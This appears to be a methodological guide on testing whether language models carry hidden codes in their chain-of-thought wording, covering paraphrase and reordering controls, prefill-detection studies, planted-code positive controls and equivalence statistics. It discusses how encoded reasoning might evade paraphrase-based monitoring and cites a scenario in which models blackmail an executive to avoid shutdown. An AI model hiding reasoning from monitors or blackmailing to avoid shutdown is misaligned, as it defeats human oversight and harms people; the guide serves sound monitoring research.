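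Matching for fluency can also remove the effect under study. If a model writes "cost" to signal that the total is odd, it will assign "cost" a higher probability than "come to" in that chain. A paraphrase that removes the signal then contains a less probable word, so choosing the most fluent paraphrases favours those that keep it. Reordering has a similar problem. The statement that the discounted pads cost £18 is harder to predict before the £20 has appeared, so putting it before the £20 makes the chain less fluent, partly because this breaks its dependence on that figure.

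A researcher should report the results with and without matching. If an effect disappears after matching, fluency may have caused it, or the matched paraphrases may not have changed the important words. Comparing how much wording changed in the matched and unmatched sets helps distinguish these explanations.

### The trial with tagged blocks

Rewriting a chain during generation adds another kind of unfamiliarity. In a small exploratory trial, the researchers who trained models on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's paraphrased chains also tried rewording each part of a chain before the model wrote the next. To divide the chain into parts, they asked the model to put its thoughts into tagged blocks. This request alone lowered accuracy on MATH by 7%.

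In an invented example, a model scores 90% when it reasons normally, 83% when it writes its reasoning in tagged blocks, and 81% when a rewriter also rewords each block. The right baseline for rewording is the tagged, unreworded chains, so the effect to report is the 2-point drop from 83% to 81%. Comparing with normal reasoning would give a drop of 9 points, because it would include the 7 points lost when the tags were added. The tags may have lowered the score because the format was unfamiliar or because the extra instruction distracted the model, and one informal trial could not show which.

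A less disruptive method is to have the software pause the model at each blank line, so the model never has to write a tag. Another proposal is to first train the model on its own chains, divided into blocks but not reworded, until the format is familiar. The researcher then compares reworded with unreworded blocks in the newly trained model. This removes the disruption from the tags, but the reworded text is still unfamiliar.

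### Noticing a change and reacting to it

A model might also react to altered text because it detects the tampering. The four open models that Napa and colleagues tested were poor at detecting changes, even when warned. Their accuracy was often below 50% when the change was a paraphrase of the first half. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, they located a paraphrased step in a low single-digit percentage of cases, but they located an irrelevant sentence about the Amazon rainforest in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases.

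The models may have had some ability to spot paraphrased steps despite the low figures, since a random guess in a chain of 50 steps would be right only 2% of the time. In one success, Kimi K2.5 noticed that a step lacked the phrase "This means", which appeared in the analysis of every other option. The rewriter, GPT-OSS-120B, was also one of the four tested models, so its paraphrases were in its own style and probably harder for it to spot.

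These results make it unlikely that the four models often recognised a paraphrase and deliberately changed their answers because of it. They don't rule out a reaction that a model cannot report, and they provide little evidence about stronger models.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested some of the proprietary models that Napa and colleagues could not test. They asked each model to choose between harmless options, such as indie games and blockbuster games, and kept the questions on which its choice was stable. They then inserted text that argued for the other option. They measured whether the model returned to its original choice and whether, when asked afterwards, it said that someone else had written part of its text.

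Claude Opus 4.5 detected about 35% of the inserted reasoning passages and never wrongly flagged its own text. When Wang and colleagues let it reason before giving its verdict, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on altered and unaltered text) rose from 72% to 96%. A detection test that requires an immediate verdict can therefore greatly underestimate what a model can notice. However, Claude's interface doesn't let researchers prefill its real reasoning, so Wang and colleagues put the text in a visible block that looked like reasoning.

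The models' reports were almost unrelated to their behavior, with a correlation of 0.08 across models and conditions. When reasoning was inserted, Opus returned to its own preference without reporting tampering in 25% of cases, and reported tampering but followed the inserted text in another 11%.

One experiment comes close to a paraphrase test. Four other models reworded the tested model's passages while keeping the same arguments. The rewording made the odds that Claude Opus 4.5 would flag a passage 4.7 times as high, which would raise a rate of 10% to about 34%. On average across all the tested models, it had almost no effect on whether they returned to their own preference.

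However, that average combines increases in some models with decreases in others. Gemini 3 Flash was no more likely to flag the reworded passages, but its odds of returning to its own preference fell by about 40%, so it reacted to the style without reporting that it had noticed it. Choosing between two kinds of game is very different from solving a mathematics problem, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

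G. and Lindsey found a possible reason for the mismatch. They let Llama-3.1-70B finish an answer, then replaced its stored representation of the question with that of a related question. This could reverse the model's verdict on whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. The part of the change along the directions for surprise and entropy had no effect on the verdict, and the rest reproduced the whole reversal. The model therefore doesn't seem to base its verdict on the surprise signal that affects how certain it is.

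It is best to test detection and accuracy in separate runs, because a warning changes how a model behaves. Warning Opus about inserted text made it 17 to 45 percentage points more likely to return to its own preference. In one condition, the warning also made Opus move away from unaltered text 12% of the time, up from 1%.

The researcher should also inspect the exact text that reaches the model. Wang and colleagues found that their testing software had inserted hidden tags into messages by GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence of who had written the text, and removing them changed the verdicts. In a paraphrase test, a tag that appeared only in the altered chains could produce an effect unrelated to wording.

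### What a rewriter can add or remove

| Influence of the rewriter | How it misleads | Control |
|---|---|---|
| It repairs errors | Accuracy rises and hides a loss | Put known errors into some chains and count the repairs |
| It adds inferences | The model has less left to work out | Add the same inferences to the original chain |
| It removes hesitation | The model checks its work less | Delete only the hesitation from the original chain |
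| It imposes its own style | The text is unlike the model's own | Use several rewriters and the tested model itself |
| It preserves a code it shares with the tested model | The test misses encoded reasoning | Use a rewriter from another developer and plant a known code |
| It shares the judge's blind spots | Damaged paraphrases pass the check | Use an unrelated judge and human readers |

If the rewriter corrects as many chains as paraphrasing spoils, overall accuracy stays the same. Reporting results separately for chains that were originally right and wrong would show both changes. Studies that keep only correctly solved problems mostly avoid this, though a chain with a right answer can still contain errors that the model corrects later.

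The most useful control is a copy of the finished paraphrase in which a program changes one fact, such as £18 to £16, so both versions have the rewriter's wording and style. Making the same edit in the original chain gives four conditions. The table shows invented probabilities that the model answers £21.

| | Discounted pads at £18 | Discounted pads at £16 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own wording | 0.96 | 0.15 |
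| Paraphrase | 0.94 | 0.20 |

The edit lowers the probability by 0.81 in the model's own wording and by 0.74 in the paraphrase, so the model still uses what the paraphrase states. If the second row had been 0.60 and 0.58, the model would have been largely ignoring the figures in the paraphrase, which would suggest general difficulty with the text more than the loss of one hidden signal. Wang and colleagues used the same kind of design, crossing what a passage argued for with who had worded it.

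von Recum and colleagues came close to this control, because their rewriter, a Qwen model, also wrote the steps and false facts that they added to other chains. Most of the models that did badly after a paraphrase coped well with one wrong step by the same rewriter, so a little text by Qwen was not enough to cause the loss. However, the added steps match the paraphrases in authorship but not in the amount of foreign text.

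If rewriters from three developers produce a similar loss, one rewriter's quirks probably aren't the cause. But chat models may share a tidy style, so it helps to have the tested model paraphrase its own chains as well. Even then, the style may not match exactly. When G. and Lindsey told Llama to play different characters, it was less certain when reading text it had written as another character. A model acting as an editor may have the same problem. Examples of the tested model's responses can help a rewriter match its style. When Wang and colleagues inserted text that imitated such examples, the model detected it less often.

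A code may survive when a model paraphrases its own reasoning, or when a closely related model does the paraphrasing. A reader of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet study objected that the model might share a code with its rewriter, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers thought this very unlikely but wanted to see the experiment repeated with other rewriters. They had tried the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku but had difficulty getting it to paraphrase such long texts.

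A researcher can test how well a rewriter destroys a code by planting one. The researcher edits several hundred chains of thought from shopping problems so that they contain "cost" when the total is odd and "come to" when it is even, then has the rewriter paraphrase them. A simple classifier predicts from each paraphrase, with all numbers hidden, whether the total is odd or even. If half of the totals are odd and the classifier scores about 50%, the signal is probably gone, while a score of 90% means that most of it survived in some form. For simple codes like this one, the result would replace the guess that the rewriter broke at least a fifth of any code.

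It matters that different models do the rewriting and the judging, because a model may not recognise its own mistakes. Adding a second judge helps less if both judges make the same errors. Suppose each misses 20% of damaged paraphrases. If their errors are independent, both miss only 4%, but if they miss the same ones, it is still 20%. High agreement between judges therefore doesn't show that they are right. Wang and colleagues found almost perfect agreement between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on whether a model had returned to its preference, but that is easier to judge than whether a long paraphrase kept every step.

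Judges may also treat text differently if they know who wrote it. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), judges' preference for their own texts was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for quality and each judge's severity. But judges gave their own texts an average score of 5.16 when the texts were labeled correctly and 4.60 when the label attributed them to another model. Researchers should therefore not tell a judge of paraphrases which version the tested model wrote.

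### Resampled and hand-edited steps

A researcher can avoid using a rewriter by letting the tested model write the replacement, a method called resampling. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared resampling with three kinds of edit. Its main tests used an office scenario in which an AI model learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models respond by blackmailing the executive or revealing the affair.

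The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern, into the chains. They wrote some themselves and took others from another model's chains or from the same model's chains in a different context. For resampling, they cut the chain at the chosen point, let the model write many possible next sentences, and kept those with the intended meaning. The table shows how often the model continued as if the sentence weren't there. The last column comes from a similar test on mathematics problems.

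| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the researchers | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model's chain | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, another context | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

In the office scenario, the models ignored resampled sentences least often. These sentences also changed the final decision much more, in some cases eliminating blackmail or whistleblowing entirely, while the other three kinds mostly had effects close to zero. In the blackmail test, sentences from the same model's other chains did no better than another model's, even though they were in the model's own style, so a sentence apparently has to fit its place in the chain as well as the model's style.

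Fluency doesn't explain the whole difference. Macar and colleagues also had an AI agent choose sentences with access to the tested model's token probabilities, and those sentences still had less effect than resampled ones. They conclude that a sentence's effect depends more on how well it matches what the model would write there than on its raw probability.

But the sentences also differed in content. One resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", responds to a particular plan, while the handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could refer to almost anything. The researchers selected resampled sentences by embedding similarity, which is too coarse to guarantee the same meaning. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the resampled sentences being more relevant.

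The mathematics results are also a reason not to assume that foreign text always has a weaker effect. In mathematics, the models ignored handwritten sentences least and resampled ones most. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. Out-of-place sentences may also attract more comment, since the models acknowledged handwritten sentences without changing course 26.2% of the time, compared with 12.6% for resampled ones. This exception matters because most paraphrase tests use mathematics problems.

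To resample wording instead of meaning, a researcher could cut the shopping chain after step 2, sample 50 versions of step 3, and keep those that still give the discounted price of the pens as £3 but word it differently. Because one step seldom decides the answer, the researcher would then continue from the new step 3 and resample step 4 in the same way. This takes a lot of compute for long chains. Macar and colleagues sampled 100 continuations per sentence, which would mean 15,000 for a chain of 150 sentences.

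If accuracy falls when a rewriter paraphrases a step but not when the original model resamples it, the cause could be the unfamiliar style, changes the rewriter made, or the loss of a code hidden in the original wording. Resampling cannot rule out a hidden code, because the model would write the same signal again. For example, if the model uses "cost" to mark odd totals, its new versions of the step will also contain "cost".

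Moving a step from a related question could solve this. If the pads cost £2.50 each instead of £5, the four pads cost £9 after the discount and the total is £12. That is an even number, so a model that uses the code would begin with "The pens come to £6". The researcher moves that sentence into the original chain, where it states the right price in the model's own style but carries the wrong signal. For comparison, the researcher does the same with the first step from a version with pads at £10, where the total is £39, an odd number, so the signal is still right. If the answer changes much more often with the sentence from the £2.50 version than with the one from the £10 version, a code is a likely explanation. The researcher can run this test without knowing which words carry the signal, as long as they have an idea of what it might convey.

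Macar and colleagues used a related method to study misleading hints. They took 40 multiple-choice questions on which a small reasoning model had followed a hint without mentioning it, and moved the beginning of each chain to the same question without the hint. The more of a chain they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The chains carried the hint's influence without mentioning the hint, but that influence needn't have been in a code. A hint can affect which facts a model recalls and how often it reconsiders, and "Wait" appeared 30% less often in the hinted chains. The effect of a moved step is therefore evidence of a code only if the step states the same facts as the one it replaces.

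## Analysing a complete test, with a worked example

The results in this example are invented. A model answers 500 mathematics problems under six conditions. In each condition it must answer immediately, and a program has removed the final answer from every chain. The two reordered versions of each chain have the same Kendall's τ and end on the same step, but only one keeps each step after the steps it depends on.

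| Condition | Correct answers | Accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited chain | 420 | 84.0% | |
| Paraphrase | 408 | 81.6% | 2.4 |
| Dependency-respecting order | 415 | 83.0% | 1.0 |
| Dependency-breaking order | 380 | 76.0% | 8.0 |
| Content edit | 250 | 50.0% | 34.0 |
| No chain | 200 | 40.0% | 44.0 |

The last two rows need checking first. The chain adds 44 points, so a damaging edit could lower the score substantially. The content edit lowers it by 34 points, so the model uses what the chain states.

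The same program also has to score every condition. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) studied whether shrunken versions of a model perform as well as the original. In one check, changing only the rule that extracts the answer from the output raised a model's accuracy on GSM8K from 23% to 57%. If paraphrasing changes the format of a model's answers, a strict extraction rule could cause a drop in measured accuracy unrelated to reasoning.

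### Counting the answers that changed

The model solves 12 fewer problems after paraphrasing, but more than 12 answers may have changed, so the researcher compares the two sets of results problem by problem.

| | Right after paraphrase | Wrong after paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Right with unedited chain | 390 | 30 |
| Wrong with unedited chain | 18 | 62 |

Write b for the number of problems that go from right to wrong, c for the number that go from wrong to right, and n for the total. A standard formula, which Tango (1998), in *Equivalence Test and Confidence Interval for the Difference in Proportions*, compares with a newer method, gives

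loss = (b − c) / n

standard error = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

With b = 30 and c = 18, the loss is 2.4 points and the standard error is 1.38 points. The 95% interval is 2.4 ± 1.96 × 1.38, or −0.3 to 5.1 points. A negative loss would mean that paraphrasing helped.

If the researcher treated the results as coming from two separate groups of 500 problems, the interval would run from −2.3 to 7.1. The researcher would then need about three times as many problems to match the precision of the paired analysis. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), which compares 40 pairs of models, the unpaired calculation typically required about twice as many. Pairing requires no extra runs because the researcher has to run the same problems in both conditions anyway.

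Readers can't calculate the interval if a paper reports only the totals, because it depends on how many answers changed in each direction. With the dependency-respecting order, the number of correct answers falls from 420 to 415. If 15 answers became wrong and 10 became right, the 90% interval for the loss is −0.6 to 2.6 points. If 55 became wrong and 50 became right, it is −2.4 to 4.4 points.

Often, many answers change from right to wrong while many others change from wrong to right. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed and original models, and the number of answers that changed in either direction was typically about five times the net change in accuracy. Accuracy was the same in 145 of the comparisons, but in 128 of those the models had solved different problems.

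Running the unedited chains a second time shows how many of the 48 changes could come from random sampling. If 40 answers change between two unedited runs, 20 in each direction, 48 is close to what random sampling alone produces. If only 5 change, the paraphrase altered many individual answers, even though the net loss is small.

A researcher who keeps only the problems that the model solved at first, as von Recum and colleagues did, will overstate the loss. In this example, 30 of the remaining 420 problems go wrong, a loss of 7.1% instead of 2.4 points, and the 18 problems that went from wrong to right are not counted. To avoid this, a researcher can use one run to select the problems, then run the unedited chains again and compare the paraphrases with the second run.

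The formula also assumes 500 separate problems. Suppose the researcher instead used 50 problems with ten chains each, and changes on the same problem have a correlation of 0.3. The variance is then 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large, so the interval for the paraphrase widens to −2.8 to 7.6. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing models, includes a correction for this. A simple alternative is to average the ten results for each problem and analyse the 50 averages.

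Chen and colleagues also used ten chains per problem. The largest standard error they give for AIME is 2.9 points, and a correlation of 0.3 would nearly double it, to about 5.6 points.

### A loss that the test neither detects nor rules out

McNemar's test is the usual test for a difference between paired results. It divides b − c by the square root of b + c, which for the paraphrase gives 12/√48 = 1.73, with a p-value of 0.08. The loss is not significant at the 5% level, and many papers would report that paraphrasing had no effect.

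That conclusion doesn't follow. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains that a non-significant result may only mean that the study was too small to detect a real effect. The interval for the paraphrase includes zero, but it also includes a loss of 5 points.

To support a claim of no meaningful effect, the researcher has to decide in advance how large an effect would still be tolerable. Suppose the researcher sets this margin at 3 points in either direction. An equivalence test then asks whether the data rule out anything larger. It consists of two one-sided tests, one against a loss of 3 points or more and one against a gain of 3 points or more, and both have to succeed:

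(3.0 − 2.4) / 1.38 = 0.43, p = 0.33

(2.4 + 3.0) / 1.38 = 3.91, p < 0.001

The data easily rule out a 3-point gain but not a 3-point loss, so the test fails. The same answer comes from checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely within the margin. It runs from 0.1 to 4.7, so it doesn't. (The interval is 90% and not 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error on its own side.)

The two kinds of test can combine in four ways.

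| | 95% interval includes zero | 95% interval excludes zero |
|---|---|---|
| 90% interval lies within the margin | No effect detected, and any effect is tolerably small | A real effect, but tolerably small |
| 90% interval extends beyond the margin | Unresolved | A real effect, perhaps too large to tolerate |

The invented paraphrase result is unresolved. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), which examines a test of whether models give in to users, also separates unresolved results from confirmed nulls. It reports one confirmed null, where 196 items were enough to rule out an effect of 4.5 points, and calls another result for the same model unresolved because the bound on the effect was 15.2 points. A difference can also be real but small enough to tolerate. In *NOLLI* (2026), four models did detectably better on puzzles in one language than in another, but the differences were at most 4.8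 points, within the 10-point margin.

A researcher can report that the test rules out a loss of more than 4.7 points, and *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) recommends stating the tightest bound in this way. But *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) rightly distinguishes such a bound from a finding of equivalence, which needs a margin chosen beforehand for a reason. This result would pass a margin of 5 points, but choosing that margin after seeing the data would not justify a claim of equivalence.

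Drug trials offer a way to choose a margin. For trials that compare a new drug with an established one, the US drug regulator's guide *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (FDA, 2016) sets the largest possible margin at the whole effect of the established drug. The usual margin is a fraction of that effect, depending on how much of the benefit must be preserved. Here the whole effect of the chain is 44 points, so a 3-point margin requires the paraphrase to preserve about 93% of it.

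No margin in average accuracy can rule out a code that the model uses rarely. If wording decides the answer on one problem in a hundred, paraphrasing lowers accuracy by at most 1 point, which is well within the margin. Detecting a code that appears only when a model plans something harmful requires testing on tasks where that could happen.

### How many problems the test needs

Even if paraphrasing made no difference at all, a test with 500 problems would have only about a 40% chance of confirming it. For an 80% chance (a power of 80%), the number of problems is

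n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × s / m²

where s is the share of answers that change and m is the margin. With s = 0.096 and m = 0.03, this gives 914 problems. The 1.645 comes from the 5% error allowed in each one-sided test. The 1.282 comes from the 20% chance of failure, split evenly because an unlucky sample can fail on either side.

Other rules give other numbers, all assuming a true loss of zero and a power of 80%.

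| Requirement | Problems needed |
|---|---|
| 90% interval below a 3-point loss | about 660 |
| 95% interval below a 3-point loss | about 840 |
| 90% interval within 3 points either way | about 910 |
| 95% interval within 3 points either way | about 1,120 |

The first two rows don't account for the possibility that paraphrasing helps. This makes them unsuitable for a claim that wording is irrelevant, because a 5-point gain after rewording would also show that wording matters. They would suit a drug trial, where a better result than expected isn't a problem. Singh's formula for two-sided equivalence uses 0.842 where the one above uses 1.282. It would give 660 problems here, but the real power with that many is only 60%.

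The 914 problems are enough only if the true loss is zero. If it is 1 point, the test needs about 1,480, because the true loss is then only 2 points below the margin. If it is 2.4 points, as observed, the test needs more than 16,000. About 1,300 new problems would be a sensible choice for a follow-up study. That gives an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of 2.4 points, and a more than 90% chance of confirming equivalence if the true loss is zero.

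Small tests can't confirm a 3-point margin even when no answer changes. In that case the standard formula gives a standard error of zero, so it can't be used, but Tango's method still works. With 30 problems, its 90% interval extends 8.3 points either side of zero, and it takes at least 88 problems to get within 3 points. Tango's method is also safer when only a few answers change. In simulations with 30 pairs and a true loss exactly at the margin, two older tests wrongly declared equivalence in up to 19% of cases, while Tango's did so in about 5% or fewer.

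### The loss from breaking dependencies

The test for order compares the two reorderings with each other, because both disturb the chain by the same amount. Of the 500 problems, the model gets 60 right only with the dependency-respecting order and 25 right only with the dependency-breaking order. Breaking the dependencies therefore causes a net loss of 35 correct answers, or 7.0 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.82 and a 95% interval of 3.4 to 10.6.

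McNemar's test gives 35/√85 = 3.80, with a p-value of about 0.0001. The whole interval also lies above the 3-point margin, so the loss is larger than the margin, not just larger than zero. Comparing the dependency-breaking order with the unedited chain would have given a loss of 8 points, but 1 of those points also appears when the steps are reordered with their dependencies intact.

A p-value this small would remain significant after correction for a fairly large number of comparisons, though a larger one might not. A study with ten models and five kinds of change makes 50 comparisons, and at the 5% level about two or three of them would look significant by chance even if none of the changes had an effect. The correction has to cover every comparison the researcher ran, including those left out of the paper.

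Both losses are easier to judge as shares of the 44 points that the chain adds.

| | Loss in points | Share of the chain's contribution | 95% interval for the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 2.4 | 5.5% | −0.7% to 11.6% |
| Broken dependencies | 7.0 | 15.9% | 7.8% to 24.0% |

These intervals treat the 44 points as exact, but that figure is also an estimate. To account for its uncertainty, the researcher can draw 500 problems at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, and recalculate the share. Doing this a few thousand times shows how much the share varies. The correction would be small here, since the paraphrase's share would be 6% with a contribution of 40 points and 5% with 48.

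The model therefore does somewhat worse when a step comes before the result it uses, but it keeps most of the chain's benefit. For wording, the researcher can conclude only that the loss is probably less than 5 points. Even a clear loss of 2.4 points could have come from damaged paraphrases.

### What each pattern of results leaves open

| Result | Explanations it leaves open | Next test |
|---|---|---|
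| No change matters, and accuracy is nearly as high without a chain | The model doesn't use the chain on this task | Use problems that the model fails without a chain |
| Changing one step does nothing, but removing the chain lowers accuracy | Other steps contain the same information, or the model recalculates it | Change all the steps that contain it and force an answer |
| The content edit lowers accuracy, and the paraphrase result lies within the margin | Wording has little effect, a code survived, or the choice of content carries information | Plant a known code, change the rewriter, or substitute other correct steps |
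| The paraphrase result is unresolved | No effect, or a loss that matters | Run more problems |
| The paraphrase lowers accuracy by more than the margin | Damaged meaning, lost hesitation, unfamiliar style or a code | Check the meaning, restore the hesitation, then use steps in the model's own style |
| Accuracy stays the same, but many answers change | Random sampling, or effects that cancel out | Run the unedited chains twice and count the changes |
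| Both reorderings lower accuracy equally | Disorder in general, or a change in which step comes last | Keep the last step fixed and vary the amount of disorder |
| Only the dependency-breaking order lowers accuracy | Reliance on the dependencies, or words such as "that" losing their meaning | Make each step self-contained and try a second pair of orders |
| Accuracy falls with a forced answer but not in free continuation | The model replaced what it lost by reasoning further | Compare the lengths of the continuations |

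The first three rows can all lead to the finding that paraphrasing makes no difference, but they have different implications for someone monitoring the model. If the model doesn't use the chain, the monitor learns very little from reading it. Redundant steps are harmless, because a person can still read the information. The monitor most needs to know about a code that survives paraphrasing.

Regulators have the same difficulty with drugs. The FDA notes that when two drugs have similar results, both may have worked or neither may have. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) adds that a trial which is poor at detecting differences makes two treatments look more alike than they are. Careless work makes a false finding of equivalence more likely, but not a false finding of superiority. Scientifically, the best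 remedy is to add a third group that receives a placebo, but this is often unethical. Tests of language models don't raise this ethical problem, so researchers can always include a condition with no chain.

The hardest information for a paraphrase test to detect is information that a model encodes in its choice of content. In the shopping problem, a model can correctly find the price of the discounted pads by writing either "10% of £20 is £2, so the pads cost £18" or "90% of £20 is £18". If the model used the first method whenever the total was odd, its choice of method would carry information about the total. Because the method is part of the content, a better paraphrase would preserve that information more reliably.

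To test for this, the researcher can have a program convert every chain to the same method. If answers change after conversion but not after an ordinary paraphrase, the choice of method may have carried information. The conversion may also have removed a useful result, such as the £2 in the first version, so the researcher should add that result to the converted chains and run the test again.

### A positive control

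A paraphrase test that finds no dependence on wording is more convincing if the same test has detected one that the researcher created. For this positive control, the researcher trains a copy of the model to depend on a harmless formatting cue, then runs the complete test on it with the same rewriter, number of problems and scoring.

For the shopping problems, the cue could be the mark in front of each step. The researcher prepares several thousand training chains and picks hyphens or asterisks for each one at random. The training answer is the ordinary total for chains with hyphens and £1 more for chains with asterisks. Nothing in the question or the wording of the steps indicates the extra pound, so the model can learn when to add it only from the marks.

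Before paraphrasing, the researcher uses a program to swap the marks in finished chains without changing any words. If the answer changes by £1 nearly every time, the model has learned to make its answer depend on the marks. The rewriter then paraphrases the original chains, and the researcher counts how often the model still gives the same answer. If it nearly always does, the rewriter has preserved the marks or replaced them consistently, and the test would miss a similar code in an ordinary model.

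A second copy of the model should train on the same chains, with the marks still random but the answer always the ordinary total. Paraphrasing should have little effect on this copy. If it harms this copy as much as the first, the harm comes from the unfamiliar text or the training, and the test hasn't detected the cue.

A cue that decides every answer is too easy to find, so the researcher can make the test harder by letting the cue matter on only some problems. Suppose it matters on one problem in ten, and without it the model picks the right one of the two totals half the time. Accuracy then falls by 5 points, which a test with a 3-point margin should detect. If the cue matters on one problem in twenty, accuracy falls by 2.5 points, which is within the margin, so a large enough test would show equivalence even though the model uses a code.

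Liu and colleagues ran a positive control of this kind on three puzzle tasks, chosen because another small model, Qwen3-4B, scored under 20% on them without a chain and over 90% with one. They trained OLMo-3-7B-Think on 5,000 chains per task, with the numbers and important words replaced according to a codebook. They also trained one version on chains about an unrelated problem and another with the answer included in the question.

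They then paraphrased each model's chain, removed it, or replaced it with one from another task. Each test detected the fault it was meant to detect. Paraphrasing identified the model with the codebook, removal identified the model that already had the answer, and replacement identified the model with irrelevant chains.

The paraphrase signal was clearest early in training and weakened later, most visibly on the task of finding the largest island in a grid. A test that works on one version of a model may therefore miss the same fault in a later version. The codebook is also rather easy to detect, because the chains no longer read like ordinary reasoning. A rewriter that doesn't know the code may garble such text, and the answer would then change because the content was lost. Hyphens and asterisks avoid this problem because the sentences remain plain English.

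Their score needs some care too. With p for the probability of the original answer before paraphrasing and p′ for its probability afterwards, it is

score = (ln p′ − ln p) / −(ln p′ + ln p)

A score of zero means no change, and −1 is the worst possible score. When the model is almost certain of its answer, tiny changes produce large scores. A fall from 0.99 to 0.97 scores −0.50, while a fall from 0.15 to 0.05 scores only −0.22. Liu and colleagues compared each trained model with a baseline instead of using a fixed cutoff, and anyone who uses the score should do the same.

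### A checklist for published results

1. Does accuracy fall clearly when the researchers remove the chain, and when they change its content? If not, a null result for wording or order means little.
2. Did the unedited chains go through the same cutting, insertion, sampling and scoring as the altered ones? If the researchers kept only solved problems, did they run the unedited chains again?
3. Could the model copy the answer from the altered chain, or work it out again in free continuation?
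4. Did anyone check the paraphrases against the originals, and could the damaged ones explain the whole loss?
5. Does the paper report how many answers changed in each direction, or only the net difference?
6. If the paper claims no effect, did the researchers choose a margin beforehand, and does the 90% interval lie within it?
7. Do the error bars treat ten chains for one problem as ten separate problems?
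8. In a reordering test, do the orders being compared have the same amount of disorder and the same last step?
9. Has the same test, with the same rewriter, detected a dependence that the researchers planted?
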